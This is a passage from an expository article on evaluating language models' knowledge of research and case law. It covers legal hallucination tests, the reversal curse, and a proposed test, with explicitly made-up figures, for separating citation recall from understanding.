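Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, chose a wrong holding in only 30.1% of the altered questions. But it answered "none of these" for 26.2% of the questions that did have a correct option, compared with under 8% for Gemini. By these figures, Gemini was better at telling the two kinds of question apart, and Jev answered "none" more often to both.

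Demir also hid the case names and, separately, showed the models only a case's citation. The models had learned much of the case law but did not depend on it for their answers, which suggests that recognising a case and interpreting a passage are partly separate abilities.

A lawyer may need more than a correct statement of a case's holding. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real case supports a claim only if it has authority in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and for the right kind of proceeding. A model might be wrong to rely on a dissenting opinion even if it describes the opinion accurately.

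### The direction of the question

A model's answer can also depend on which part of a fact the question gives. Berglund and colleagues (2023) called this the reversal curse, in a paper of the same name. They found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent 33% of the time.

Celebrities appear in far more text than their parents do, so the researchers also trained models on invented facts. One was that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed it, the models gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. They could easily reverse the statement when it was in the prompt, so their difficulty was in recalling a fact they had learned in the other order. People have a milder form of this problem. Most take longer to say which letter comes before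 Q than which comes after it.

References have a fixed order too, usually authors, title and journal. This may help explain why the models in *EconCausal* so rarely identified a paper from a description of the study. Some of them might have been able to state the findings if given the titles. Testing in only one direction can't distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it can recall only when prompted in the other direction.

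### A test that could separate recall from understanding

No published study seems to have measured memory for references and use of the findings on the same set of papers. A test could do this by asking three things about each paper:

- The record: who published it, where and when.
- The finding: what the study showed.
- An application: what the finding implies for a new case.

A tester can ask a model for a study's citation record, its finding, and an application of that finding. If a hypothetical study found that a fertiliser raises crop yields on clay soil and lowers them on sand, the application question could be whether the fertiliser would help a farmer with a sandy field. A model that gets the record right but the finding wrong has memorised a string of text. If it gets the finding right but the application wrong, it can repeat the result but not use it. Models that learn a fact in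 one direction often fail to recall it in the other, which is known as the reversal curse, so the tester should ask for the finding given the record and for the record given the finding.

The test also needs false statements. For half of the papers, the tester would reverse the finding, for example by stating that a fertiliser helps on sand when the paper found that it does not. For the other half, the tester would state the true finding, to catch models that reject everything. The tester would then ask the model whether each statement is correct.

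Finally, the tester needs papers published after the model's training ended. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, used such papers to study which references GPT-4 suggests, and Liu and colleagues did the same with newer models. Here they would serve three purposes:

| What the model gets | What the result measures |
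|---|---|
| The question about an unseen paper, without the text | How often a model can guess the answer from general knowledge |
| The same question, with the full text | How well it can use a finding that it doesn't have to remember |
| The same question, with the finding reversed in the text | Whether it follows the text or its own expectations |

The first condition matters because many findings are predictable. If a model can predict that a fertiliser helps, a correct answer isn't evidence that it learned the finding from the paper.

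### An illustrative result

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a tester asks a model about 200 older papers, half famous and half obscure. Each application question has two possible answers. When the model answers questions about unseen papers without being given the text, it gets 50% right, the same as chance.

| | Application right | Application wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record right | 78 | 12 | 90 |
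| Record wrong | 72 | 38 | 110 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The model answered the application question correctly for 87% of the papers whose record it knew and for 65% of the others. Recall of the record looks like a fairly good sign of understanding. But the picture changes when the tester splits the papers by fame:

| | Record right | Application right, of these | Record wrong | Application right, of these |
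|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Obscure | 10 | 6 (60%) | 90 | 54 (60%) |

Within each level of fame, the model shows no better understanding of papers whose citation records it knows. It does better on famous papers in both recall and understanding, and that alone produces the gap in the first table. An adequate test would need more than two levels of fame and more papers in the smallest groups.

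The tester should also allow for guessing. If the model picks one of two answers at random whenever it doesn't know how to apply a finding, and it knows how to apply a share *k* of the findings, it will get *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of the answers right on average. A score of 90% then implies that it knows how to apply 80% of the findings, and a score of 60% implies only 20%.

By this estimate, the model can't apply the finding for 24 of the 90 papers whose record it gave correctly (20% of the 80 famous ones and 80% of the 10 obscure ones), so it has only memorised those records as strings. It can also apply the finding for 34 of the 110 papers whose record it got wrong (80% of the 20 famous ones and 20% of the 90 obscure ones), like a person who knows a result but has forgotten the source. A citation test alone would therefore misjudge the model's understanding of 58 of the 200 papers.

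The model's results on the papers supplied in full would show what causes the failures. If it answers 95% of the application questions about them correctly, most of its errors on older papers come from not remembering them, and a search tool should help, but if it gets only 60% right, finding the paper won't be enough.

The tester could also include the correct reference, but not the paper's text, with each question about an older paper. If the answers improve, the reference helps the model recall what it has stored about the study. Windisch and colleagues ran a similar test in which they gave models only the DOI of a cancer trial, and the answers were little better than guesses. But a DOI may be a poor cue, because people rarely refer to a trial by its DOI, and a title and first author might work better.
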